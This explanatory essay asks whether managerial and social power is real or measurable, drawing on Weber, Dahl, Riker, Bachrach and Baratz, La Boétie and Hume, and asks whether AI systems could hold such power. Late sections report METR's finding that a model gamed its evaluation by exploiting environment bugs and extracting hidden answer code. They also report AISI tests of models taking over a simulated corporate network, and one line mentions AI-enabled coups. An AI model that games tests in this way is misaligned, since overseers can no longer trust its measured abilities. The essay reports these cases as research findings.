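# Is social and managerial power real, and could AI systems acquire it?

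## What are technical and social power, and what would make one an illusion?

Power, in the widest sense, is the capacity to bring about effects. Writers on politics and organisations mostly care about a narrower kind, the power that one person has through other people, as when a minister raises a tax, a general moves an army, or a manager reassigns staff to another project. They have long argued about how to define and measure it, and some of them, thinking mainly of managers, have called it an illusion. The same doubt now applies to AI systems, which can write working code but may or may not be able to change what an institution does.

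Suppose a company's website goes down one morning. An engineer finds that a server has failed because its disk is full, clears the disk and restarts the server, and the site comes back. That afternoon a manager tells her team to drop a planned redesign and spend the next month on reliability. A month later the site fails less often. Both the engineer and the manager seem to have got something done.

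An outsider can check the engineer's part fairly easily. The server's logs record which commands ran and when the site returned, and a sceptic can fill the disk of a spare machine, watch it fail and apply the same fix. The manager's part is harder to check, because the outsider has only an order and a later improvement. The team might have turned to reliability anyway after a morning of angry calls from customers, or half of them might have quietly carried on with the redesign. The outsider doesn't know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the order, and nobody can rerun the month to find out.

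A similar case occurred at OpenAI. On 1 December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". He called for a surge of work on ChatGPT and for delays to other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, within two weeks, but the timing alone does not show that the memo caused the release. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the model had been in the works for months and the timing of its release had no direct link to the code red, though the extra resources and focus had helped. She did not say how much they helped, and she was not a neutral witness. The postponements seem to be better evidence of Altman's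 power, because OpenAI was counting on advertising and an expanded shopping service for revenue, and the staff seem unlikely to have put those off unprompted.

### Power to and power over

The engineer has technical power, the ability to bring about a result by working on things (machines, code, materials) without needing anyone's compliance. Social power is the ability to bring about a result by getting other people to act differently than they otherwise would have. Managerial power is social power that comes with a post in an organisation. In practice, technical and social power are not entirely separate, since the engineer could log in only because somebody had given her a password, although nobody else had to agree after that.

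Philosophers draw a related distinction between "power to", which is a person's ability to do or achieve something, and "power over", which is a relation between two parties. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) explains that Alice having power over Bob means, at a minimum, that she can get him to do things he wouldn't otherwise do. The political scientist Robert Dahl had turned that idea into a measure in 1957. Suppose Alice wants Bob's corporate secrets. She can threaten to have his arm broken, which changes his options. She can show him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, which changes his beliefs and desires. Or she can hack his computer so that his emails upload themselves to her server. Lazar counts all of these as power over Bob. In the terms above, however, the hack is technical power, because it doesn't require Bob to comply and he may never find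 out about it. Someone can therefore sometimes influence other people's affairs without any social power.

Theorists disagree about which notion is basic. According to *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023), one camp reduces all social power to power over others, while a rival camp starts from the power to effect outcomes. *Conversation analysis and power* summarises Pansardi's view that "power over" and "power to" pick out the same social facts, in which somebody changes another person's incentives and obtains an outcome. That is nearly right for the manager, but she can have power over her team without having the power to fix the site. Her team may obey her to the letter and work on reliability for a month, yet the site may crash as often as before. Much of the argument about managers depends on this difference.

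Lazar and Steven Lukes also disagree about who can hold power over people. Lazar's rough test is that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. He thinks that chatbots such as ChatGPT meet these conditions in relation to their users. Lukes, whose book *Power: A Radical View* first appeared in 1974, rejects this view in a recent preface published by Circus Bazaar. He argues that people attribute social power to agents they can hold responsible, and that machines and algorithms are not such agents. He is sympathetic to the view that large AI models are a cultural technology, like printing and libraries. Much of this disagreement is about what the word "power" means. Both could accept that an AI system has practical influence, meaning a measurable effect on what an institution decides or does, whether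 or not it has a recognised right to decide.

### Orders, obedience and the right to command

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, distinguished power (*Macht*) from *Herrschaft*, which his English translator rendered as "imperative control". Power is the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", whatever the basis of that probability. Imperative control is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. Weber thought the concept of power was too broad to be much use to sociology, because almost any personal quality or circumstance can put someone in a position to impose his will.

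Weber's example is a big bank that forces smaller banks into a cartel. The bank has power because it gets its way against resistance. It has imperative control only if its management can also give the smaller banks orders that they will probably obey because they are orders, whatever the content, and can supervise how they carry them out. The reverse case matters more for offices. When a team does as it is told out of habit, which Weber calls "discipline", its manager scores high on obedience, but that score doesn't show whether she could prevail if the team objected.

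Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. In a modern organisation it attaches to a post, so whoever takes over the post takes over the right. According to Weber, people who obey an official owe their obedience to an impersonal set of rules, and only within the limits those rules set. A manager can tell her team what to work on, for example, but not where to spend their holidays. Real authority, the effective control over what an organisation decides, may lie with somebody else. Formal authority is legitimate when those who obey believe that the person in command has the right to command them. Weber held that custom, affection and self-interest are not a reliable enough basis for a system of command, and that belief in legitimacy normally has to supplement them. But he added that many people submit without this belief, some feigning loyalty out of self-interest and others because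 they are helpless.

The social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven sorted power in 1959 by the reason that the other person has for going along. They named five bases:

- reward: she can give me something I want
- coercion: she can punish me
- legitimacy: she has a right to ask
- reference: I identify with her and want to be like her
- expertise: she knows more about this than I do

A formal position supplies the first three, up to a point. The last two belong to the person, which is why the engineer may have more influence than the manager in a meeting about servers.

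### Wentworth's three notions, and a reply

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), divides the subject differently and illustrates each notion of power with a historical figure.

Dominance is the power of someone others back down from. Zhu Di showed it in 1402, when he overthrew his nephew Zhu Yunwen, the reigning emperor of China, and took the throne. Bargaining power is what a person can get in exchange because others want what he has. The founder of Instagram had it, although he gave orders to hardly anyone. His company had about a dozen employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. A third kind of power is simply getting what one wants. In 1774 Benjamin Jesty, an English farmer, infected his wife and sons with cowpox to protect them from smallpox. Zhu Di could not have ordered this done, despite his armies,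 because nobody at his court knew about cowpox. Jesty's power was technical, except that he needed his wife to agree to be infected.

Wentworth thinks dominance matters less than people's instincts suggest. He sees it as a simple evolved trick that helps animals of limited intelligence avoid damaging fights, and he expects more capable agents, including future AI systems, to make little use of it. He also thinks hierarchies scale badly. Once a company grows past a small size, its decisions have to wait for the attention of the few people at the top, whereas a market conveys information and incentives through prices.

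A reader replied under his post that this is backwards. The reader argued that dominance underlies defence, law, taxes and public spending, so it will stay crucial however intelligent the agents are. The reader also expected cheap intelligence to make insights like Jesty's available to everybody, so that a lack of insight would no longer be what keeps people from getting what they want.

Wentworth used the word to mean the tendency to back off and signal submission, which may well be a quirk of animal psychology, while the reader used it to mean the credible ability and willingness to harm chosen targets. On the reader's meaning, the reply seems right, because a cleverer taxpayer is just as exposed to the bailiffs and probably sees the threat more clearly. The reply proves less about managers, since a state could keep its monopoly on force, use it to enforce property and contracts, and leave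 everything else to trade and reputation, with few bosses anywhere. The reader doubted that such a state would survive against rivals more intent on dominance. The history of offices won't settle that question, because it is about war.

### What "power is an illusion" can mean

Someone who calls social power an illusion could be making any of these claims:

1. The no-effect claim: power-holders' orders make no difference to what happens.
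2. The belief claim: social power exists only while people believe in it.
3. The overestimation claim: power-holders have some power, but less than they and others suppose.

People switch between these three claims and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Yet any one of them can be true when the other two are false.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre best illustrates the no-effect claim in a passage of *After Virtue* (1981), reprinted in Education State's *Management, Research & Masquerades* (2016). He suggests that when a manager uses his supposed skill and the desired result follows, we may be watching the equivalent of a clergyman who happens to pray for rain just before a drought ends. The prayer did not cause the rain. The belief claim fails here because the congregation's faith, however strong, gives the clergyman no power over the weather. The overestimation claim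 also fails, because he has no such power to exaggerate. An office equivalent is a manager who orders her staff to do what they had already begun.

An example of the belief claim is Weber's charismatic leader, whom people follow because they believe he has exceptional or even supernatural gifts. If he keeps failing, and above all if his followers don't benefit from his leadership, his authority is likely to disappear. Weber's example is the Chinese monarch, for whom a drought or flood counted as a sign that he lacked the quality a true Son of Heaven must have. He then had to do public penance and might even have to abdicate. But while people believe in such a leader, he sends people to war who would otherwise have stayed at home, so the no-effect claim is false of him. People also don't have to overestimate his power, since a prophet may know exactly how many will march when he calls, even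 if he is wrong about why.

The overestimation claim fits Jacob Kaplan-Moss's account of his first time as a manager. His team was struggling with a technical transition, and he assumed they would have to listen now that he was the boss. He ordered people about and argued with his fellow managers, and things got worse. His staff lost the respect they'd had for him as a colleague, and the other managers stopped paying attention to him. His orders had effects, but not the ones he wanted. The belief claim doesn't follow either. A boss who controls people's pay can keep some power over staff who think he shouldn't be in charge, just as Weber's helpless subjects submit to a ruler whose right to rule they don't accept. That boss can still expect far more from his title than he will get.

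MacIntyre's considered view is closer to the third claim, though he is often read as making the first, and his clergyman example encourages that reading. He grants that what managers do has effects and that people suffer gravely from them, but he denies that managers can choose those effects. To mould an organisation at will, he argues, a manager would need law-like generalisations to predict what an action will produce, and social science has none to offer. In the terms used earlier, he thinks managers have a good deal of power over people but little power to bring about what they intend.

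The demand for laws is the weak step in the argument. An engineer who clears a full disk relies on local knowledge of one machine, and a manager who knows her six colleagues may be able to predict them well enough to run a project. MacIntyre foresaw this defence and did not dispute such modest competence, but he replied that it could never justify power on the scale that large corporations wield. He may be right, but his reply is about what managers deserve, and it assumes that somebody is wielding the power. His later work was kinder to managers. Church Life Journal's *MacIntyre, Management, and the Possibility of Virtuous Work* quotes his praise for the managers of the early BBC, who had a less visible kind of effect by giving programme-makers the space and resources to pursue ends they shared.

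The difference matters in practice for AI systems. If the no-effect claim is true, a system in a manager's post gains nothing from the post, however intelligent it is. If orders do move people and the belief claim is true, a system could hold that kind of power only as long as people kept treating its orders as ones to obey.

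## Why is social power harder to verify than technical power?

We can't tell whether a manager's orders have no effect, or just less than she thinks, without some idea of what her staff would have done otherwise. Dahl based his definition of power on this comparison in his 1957 article *The Concept of Power*. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right-hand side of the road. They all do, but they would have done so anyway, and people would think him mentally ill if he claimed to have made them do it. He then imagined a policeman at a junction where most traffic goes straight ahead. If the drivers turn when the policeman orders them to, people would accept that he has power over them.

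Suppose a man on a street corner commands drivers to keep right, and a policeman at an intersection orders them to turn. A film of either scene would show a command followed by drivers doing as commanded. But the drivers would have kept right without the man on the corner, while most of them would have driven straight on without the policeman. Only the policeman changes what people do, and Dahl set out to measure that change.

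### Power as a subtraction

Dahl put the comparison into a formula:

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

Here w is something A does, such as giving an order, and x is the response. P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". M stands for Weber's *Macht*.

In his worked example, a student called Jones has about a 1% chance of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it, the chance is still 1%, so M is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, and asking politely gives the professor no power over Jones's holiday reading. If the professor threatens to fail him for not reading it, the chance rises to 99%, and M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The professor and the student are the same in both cases, so a figure for someone's power means little unless it comes with the means used and the response sought.

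These terms make it easier to distinguish the different claims that power is an illusion. If the no-effect claim is right, M is zero for power-holders' orders. If the overestimation claim is right, M is above zero but lower than people think. If the belief claim is right, M may be large today but would fall to zero if people stopped believing. M can also be negative. Dahl gives the example of a boy who would have stayed at home on Saturday morning, but goes swimming as soon as his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. If a manager's orders reliably backfire in this way, the no-effect claim is false.

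An observer can usually estimate the chance of the response with the order by counting how often people complied. The chance without the order is harder to estimate. In the Jones example, the professor stipulates both numbers and adds that nothing else relevant in Jones's life has changed. An observer in an office can't assume that. Suppose a manager orders a month of reliability work on ten occasions, always after the website has crashed, and her team does the work nine times. In ten months without a crash she gives no such order, and the team does reliability work once. The formula gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which looks like a lot of power, but the crashes may have prompted both the orders and the work. If the team would have done the work nine times out of ten after any crash, even without an order, her true M is zero. To find out, the observer needs records of months with a crash and no order,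 which don't exist here.

MacIntyre's clergyman could get a high score in the same way if he prayed for rain only when clouds were gathering. Dahl wrote that separating cause from mere association leads into "messy epistemological problems", and he deliberately left open whether power is a kind of cause. That was reasonable for his article, but anybody who applies the formula to a real manager still has to work out whether the manager caused the result.

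### Who runs the XYZ Corporation?

Some false claims to power are easier to rule out. For A to have power over B, Dahl required that A act before B responds and that there be some connection between them, since a person can't have power over people his actions never reach.

The requirement about timing matters in his example of the XYZ Corporation. Whenever the company's president announces a new policy, the top officials comply at once, so he appears to run the company. But an investigator discovers that the head of the sales department had proposed each policy to the president beforehand. The head of sales now seems to hold the real authority, although the president has the formal authority.

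The head of sales only seems to hold the power, because the investigator has looked only at policies that the president announced. If the head of sales proposed fifty policies and the president announced five, the president has a veto and uses it often. The head of sales may also have learned to propose only what the president already wanted. A modern company's emails and chat logs would make it much easier to tell who suggested what first, but they wouldn't show what either man would have done without the other.

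### Thirty-four senators

Legislatures look like a better place to measure power, because they vote often and keep records. Dahl describes how he, James March and a colleague named Nasatir studied the 34 US senators who held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954. They wanted to rank the senators by their influence over the Senate's votes, separately for foreign policy and for tax and economic policy.

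Ideally they would have known how often the Senate passed a bill when a given senator worked for it, when he worked against it and when he did nothing. Call these rates p(for), p(against) and p(nothing). His power when he supports a bill is p(for) − p(nothing), and his power when he opposes one is p(nothing) − p(against). If the two are added, p(nothing) cancels out:

M* = p(for) − p(against)

Nobody had systematic records of what senators did before a vote, let alone of when they did nothing, so the researchers took each senator's recorded vote as a sign of what he had been working for beforehand.

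In the end they used a related method that compared senators in pairs. Senator George, for example, would rank above Senator Knowland if the Senate passed measures more often when George voted for them and Knowland against than when the reverse was true. Thirty-four senators make 561 possible pairs, and the researchers tabulated 158 of them for foreign policy and 206 for tax and economic policy. George ranked in the top group in both fields, as most seasoned observers of the Senate would have expected, and Dahl judged the overall results roughly consistent with general knowledge.

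Dahl then explained why they might still be wrong. Suppose a senator never tries to influence anybody, but guesses before each vote which way the majority will go and votes the same way. If he always guesses right, the Senate passes every measure he votes for and rejects every measure he votes against, so p(for) is 1, p(against) is 0, and M* has its maximum value of 1. He looks like the most powerful senator, yet every result would have been the same if he had been absent. If there is any power here, the Senate has it over him. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon.

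Dahl calls a senator a satellite if he copies one colleague's votes instead of following the majority, as a chameleon does. Senator Hoey also ranked near the top in both fields. If he had copied George's votes, he would have ranked as high as George without influencing anyone. Dahl said he had no evidence that Hoey did this, but the ranking alone can't rule it out.

The three senators at the top of the foreign-policy ranking, Hayden and Magnuson (who tied) and Chavez, had not served a full year on the Foreign Relations Committee during the period, according to the notes to the ranking. That is some reason to doubt that the ranking measures influence. The senators may have had influence by other routes, or they may have been good at ending up on the winning side, and the votes don't show which.

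In principle, a researcher could solve this by counting a chameleon as having done nothing and looking only at the bills for which each senator really worked. But this requires observations of what senators did before each vote, and Dahl doubted that such observations would ever exist in large numbers. He asked which institutions were likely to have them if the Senate didn't. An ordinary company probably has even fewer. If a manager waits until she can tell what her team prefers, and then announces it as her decision, her team will appear to obey her almost every time.

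Some comparisons of power would have no answer even with perfect data. Dahl could get ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon exam when they would rather have left town, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the parking limit. Dahl thought it made no sense to ask whether he or the police had more power, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in the probability of the response into a single scale.

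His article ends with an argument between two imaginary researchers. One wants to replace the concept of power with a separate concept for each way of measuring it, called "Power 1", "Power 2" and so on. The other replies that the general definition is still useful as a standard, because researchers can use it to say how their actual measures are defective. The second researcher seems to be right, because someone who defined power as a high score in the Senate rankings could not explain why it was wrong to rank the chameleon first.

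### When there is no event to observe

All these methods start from something visible, such as an order or a vote. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) argues that visible events are often a poor guide to power.

Bachrach and Baratz imagine an armed sentry who shouts "Halt or I'll shoot!" at a man in uniform. The man halts, perhaps because of the gun, or perhaps because he is a trained soldier who obeys sentries as a matter of course and would have stopped just as promptly for an unarmed one. In the second case, Bachrach and Baratz say the sentry has no power over the soldier, because they use the word "power" only where people comply for fear of a penalty. On the broader definition of social power, the sentry does have some, though it doesn't come from the gun, since the soldier would presumably have walked on if nobody had shouted.

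The example complicates the counterfactual, because removing the shout and removing the gun give different answers. A manager's team may likewise have several of French and Raven's reasons for going along with her. To find out which mattered, an observer would have to remove them one at a time, but in most offices they come and go together.

Suppose a saboteur ignores a sentry and tries to smash through the gate, and the sentry shoots him dead. The shooting is easy to observe, but Bachrach and Baratz count it as a failure of power because the saboteur did not obey. They make the same point about President Truman, who dismissed General MacArthur in 1951 and so admitted that he could not get him to comply. An observer who counts dismissals and punishments may therefore be counting failures of power, while a successful threat never has to be carried out and may leave no trace.

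Power can also work through people's expectations of how others will react, which the political theorist Carl Friedrich called the "rule of anticipated reactions". Suppose a president sends Congress only bills that most of its members already like, and Congress passes every one. Bachrach and Baratz say that this record hardly shows he has power over Congress. Checking that causes come before effects wouldn't reveal the problem, because the president proposes each bill before Congress votes on it.

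In other cases, the people with less power anticipate how those with more will react. Bachrach and Baratz take an example from Vidich and Bensman's study of a small town they called Springdale. The town's school administrators had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, because they knew that the town held to rural values, settled everything by unanimous vote and had few professionals among its leaders. Nobody made a proposal for the leaders to reject. The leaders may have had a good deal of power over the schools, but a researcher who read the minutes of the town's meetings would have found no sign of it.

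Bachrach and Baratz use the term "nondecision" for cases where the prevailing values, accepted rules and existing power relations stop a complaint from becoming an issue that somebody has to decide. Dahl's formula can't easily handle these cases because it compares what happens when A acts with what happens when A doesn't, and in a nondecision A may not have done anything for years.

Bachrach and Baratz answer the objection that a nondecision is a non-event, which nobody can observe, by saying that a researcher can observe the complaint that people have and the customs that discourage them from raising it. They also deny that this requires mind-reading, since courts infer people's intentions from their behaviour all the time. They concede that their approach is less workable than Dahl's. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that the idea conflates covert control by particular people with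 a general bias in how a community works, and that it encourages researchers to pay too much attention to minor details of politics.

The reply seems adequate for Springdale, where the administrators knew what they wanted and could tell an interviewer. It is weaker where people have no complaint they could name. Interviews can show that the administrators held back, but not that the town's leaders would have stopped them. Bachrach and Baratz mention, in a footnote, people who grudgingly conform to what they think somebody wants and later find they had misread him. If that happened in Springdale, the leaders affected the schools without wanting to or knowing it.

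Some theorists would say that people who get their way like this are often lucky rather than powerful. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, attribute this view to Brian Barry and Keith Dowding. Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and says power depends on how much opposition you could overcome if you did try. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. Dowding calls capitalists "systematically lucky" because politicians who need a healthy economy to win elections will look after business without being asked. Lukes and Haglund object that business constrains politicians by going about its ordinary affairs, and that such a regular pattern can't be chance.

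Dowding suggests testing whether capitalists have power or were only lucky by seeing if they can respond when somebody challenges their interests. This is sensible, but it requires a serious challenge, and groups that always get their way tend not to face many.

### Five definitions and a vote

Besides the lack of evidence, Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, found that theorists disagreed about what power meant. He compared five formal definitions from roughly the previous decade. One was by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, and the others were by the political scientists James March and Robert Dahl, the psychologist Dorwin Cartwright and the sociologist Georg Karlsson. Riker concluded that they had at least four distinct meanings, each reasonable by itself.

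To bring out the difference, Riker imagined three people who have equal chances of influencing an outcome and no chance of influencing one another. They might be three members of a committee who vote by secret ballot and never speak. The definitions disagree about whether there is any power in the room:

| Definition | What it counts as power | Result for the three people |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley and Shubik | the chance of casting the deciding vote | 1/3 each |
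| March | the ability to narrow the range of outcomes | equal, with no number attached |
| Dahl | the change A makes in the probability of B's response | 0 for every pair |
| Cartwright | the strongest push A can give B, less B's resistance | 0 for every pair |
| Karlsson | the gap between the best and the worst that A can do to B | 0 for every pair |

The split resembles the one between "power to" and "power over". Shapley and Shubik define power as a share in deciding the outcome, which can't disappear because something always happens and somebody's vote settles it. Dahl defines it as getting other people to act differently, which may not happen at all. Someone who says that nobody on a committee has power may therefore be right by Dahl's definition and wrong by Shapley and Shubik's.

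Riker traced the disagreement to two ideas of cause. One treats a cause as a recipe, something people can do to get a result, such as heating iron to make it glow. A recipe leaves other conditions unstated. A monopolist can raise the price by cutting supply, for example, but only if demand stays the same. The other idea treats a cause as the complete set of conditions that were necessary and sufficient for the result. "I told them to do it and they did" is a recipe. It leaves out the crash that morning, the team's own worries and their skills. A manager can have a recipe that works and still be a small part of the full explanation, which may be one reason managers and their critics end up arguing about different things.

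Riker admitted that his first impulse was to abandon the concept of power altogether. He expected little sympathy from his colleagues, so he recommended instead that every definition of power state which idea of cause it relies on, and that new definitions focus on outcomes, as Shapley and Shubik's does.

Their definition has the great advantage that anyone can compute it. Riker gives the example of three voters, A with 50 votes, B with 49 and C with 1, who decide by simple majority, so that 51 votes win. Imagine that they join a coalition one after another. The voter whose arrival brings it to 51 is the pivot. There are six possible orders:

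- A, B, C: B is the pivot
- A, C, B: C is the pivot
- B, A, C: A is the pivot
- B, C, A: A is the pivot, because B and C together have only 50
- C, A, B: A is the pivot
- C, B, A: A is the pivot, for the same reason

A is the pivot in four of the six orders, and B and C are each the pivot in one. Their Shapley-Shubik values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because each of them can win only by joining A. Anyone can check this result by going through the six orders again, and it doesn't depend on belief, reputation or charisma.

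Social power can be computed exactly where the rules are fixed and complete, but someone still has to choose what to count. Riker tried an alternative index that credits everyone needed for the winning coalition, not only the last to arrive. For the same votes, it gives 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. Both calculations are correct, but they give A different leads over the others.

Now suppose C owes B money and always votes as B says. B effectively controls 50 votes, the same as A, and neither can win without the other. B's share of power should rise from 1/6 to 1/2, and C's should fall to zero, but the Shapley-Shubik index stays the same because it is computed from the committee's rules, which haven't changed. The index measures formal authority, which matches real authority only if nobody has influence over anybody else outside the rules. Shapley and Shubik restricted their definition to bodies in which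 voting alone settles the outcome, and few managers work in such bodies.

### How a technical test differs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

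Dahl meant his formula only for relations between people, but it is useful to apply it to this result. The chance of a complete takeover is about 0.6 with the newer version of Mythos Preview at work and zero without an attacker, so M, the difference between the two, is about 0.6. The second probability, which nobody could find for the manager, is known here because a simulated network can't be taken over without an attacker. It is nearly as easy to establish for the engineer who clears a full disk, since full disks don't usually empty on their own, and she can check by leaving a spare machine alone for a while.

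Six successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate, because they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. Testers can narrow that range by running the test more often, restoring the network to its original state and starting the model afresh before each attempt. They can also give other models the identical task, which avoids the trouble Dahl had in comparing his students with the parking police.

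Social power is hard to verify partly because testing it can change it. Once a professor has threatened a student, the student knows what kind of professor he is dealing with, so a second trial would measure something else. Bachrach and Baratz point out that people often use up their power by exercising it. A president who trades a job for a senator's vote has one job fewer to offer next time, and a threat that is never carried out gradually stops frightening anyone. If a manager gave a series of pointless orders just to measure how many her team obeyed, the number would probably fall because the orders themselves would use up her authority.

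The network test is also easier to trust because it has a clear pass mark. The model has either taken over the whole network or it hasn't, and an observer's disbelief doesn't change the state of the machines. But beliefs about a manager's influence can change how much she has. If a rumour spreads that she has lost her influence, she may lose what remained of it, and if researchers announce that she has a lot, people may start to defer to her.

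Social power can still be tested by experiment. Researchers can give advice to a random half of a large group and use the other half's behaviour to estimate what the advised half would have done without it. This works well for AI systems, because one system can advise thousands of people separately. Researchers who study chief executives have to rely on comparisons between leaders or between firms, because a company normally has only one chief executive at a time.

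Even a clean technical result is weak evidence of what a model can do outside the test conditions. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts, so AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. With defenders present, the outcome would depend partly on what people noticed and how they reacted, which would bring back some of the problems of measuring social power.

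### When the pass mark is in doubt

Technical tests can also mismeasure technical ability. METR, a non-profit, measures AI models by their "50% time horizon". It gives a model a large set of software tasks, records how long skilled people take to do each one, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

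In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. By cheating, METR means that a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended enormously on what the testers did about such attempts:

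| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still believed the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it based this belief on the long-run trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared.

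Unlike in the manager's case, the testers knew what had produced the results, because they could see the model's attempts. But they hadn't settled what should count as success. A person who finds the answer key has shown some ability, though not the one the examiner meant to test. A stricter rule would settle part of the matter, and repeating the test under that rule would settle more, so the testers were in a better position than Dahl was with the Senate.

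Outsiders still have to take some of METR's evaluation on trust. OpenAI gave METR special access to the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions because of their review. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A sceptic can't fully repeat the test without OpenAI's cooperation.

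Even without cheating, a test stops measuring much once a model can pass nearly all of it. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a range as wide as 5 to 66 because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. A deeper problem, he adds, is that most such tests use self-contained tasks with easily checked answers. Office work often depends on other people, its goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether somebody did it well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that choosing self-contained, easily checked tasks makes AI systems look considerably more capable than they are in real research work. He may overstate the gap, but tests marked by a computer do leave out work that a computer can't mark.

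METR has since tried to include messier work. It published its next set of results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the rest of the title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

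These results suggest that AI systems are still weaker at judgement than at coding, but they depend on researchers' opinions in a way that evidence of a captured network doesn't. A design passes if METR's researchers think it useful, and other researchers might have disagreed. Most of a manager's work is closer to designing something than to clearing a disk, since somebody has to judge whether spending a month on reliability was a good idea.

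## If power rests on belief, is it unreal?

If a rumour that a manager has lost influence can make her lose the rest of it, her influence must depend partly on what people believe about it. Some writers have gone much further and argued that all power over other people rests on the opinions of those who obey. The arguments for this view, the belief claim, show something about how such power can end, but not that it is unreal.

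### Two eyes and two hands

Étienne de La Boétie was a young law student in France when he wrote *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (translated in 1942) around 1550. He asked how a single tyrant can rule a million people. A tyrant has two eyes and two hands like anybody else, so his subjects must supply the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them. La Boétie concluded that his subjects can bring him down without attacking him if they stop serving him. He will then fall like a huge statue whose pedestal has been pulled away.

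La Boétie thought obedience came from force, habit and self-interest as well as belief. He conceded that people sometimes have to submit to force, as Athens did under the Thirty Tyrants. Later generations then obey out of habit, because they have never known anything else. But he considered self-interest the real foundation of tyranny. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand govern provinces or handle money under the six hundred. By the end of the chain, he thought, almost as many people gain from tyranny as would prefer liberty. A tax collector in the middle of the chain may therefore obey because he profits, without having any illusions about the tyrant.

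La Boétie advised, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." This may be true of a whole people, but it is false of nearly every person in it, because a peasant who resolves alone to stop serving can still be punished by soldiers who haven't stopped.

Almost two centuries later, David Hume started from the same puzzle in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that the governed always have force on their side, so their governors have only opinion to support them. Even a sultan of Egypt, who could drive his subjects like animals, had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who enforced his rule, by their opinion. Obedient machines could remove that dependence, which is one worry about AI-enabled coups.

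Hume had several opinions in mind. People may think that they benefit from having a government and couldn't easily get a better one, or that their rulers have a right to power. They also have opinions about who has a right to property. Hume thought that fear and the hope of reward strengthen a ruler's authority but can't create it. A tyrant can physically overpower only a few people by himself, so anyone else who fears him must expect others to carry out his threats. The rest of his power has to come from our own opinion or from "the presumed opinion of others".

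That last phrase deals with the peasant's difficulty. A man who thinks the tyrant has no right to rule still has good reason to obey if he expects the soldiers to obey, and each soldier has the same reason if he expects the other soldiers to obey. So the belief that keeps a ruler in place may be about what other people will do. In principle, a ruler could keep his power after everybody had privately stopped believing in his right to it.

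Hume also noticed that opinion limits what a ruler can order. The sultan could take any individual's life and fortune but could not impose new taxes, while a French king could tax his subjects as he pleased but could not safely attack their lives and fortunes. The number of soldiers each ruler had wouldn't explain that difference. In an essay on the origins of government by consent, Hume described people's habitual obedience to the earliest chieftains as "voluntary, and therefore precarious".

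### Orders that need accepting

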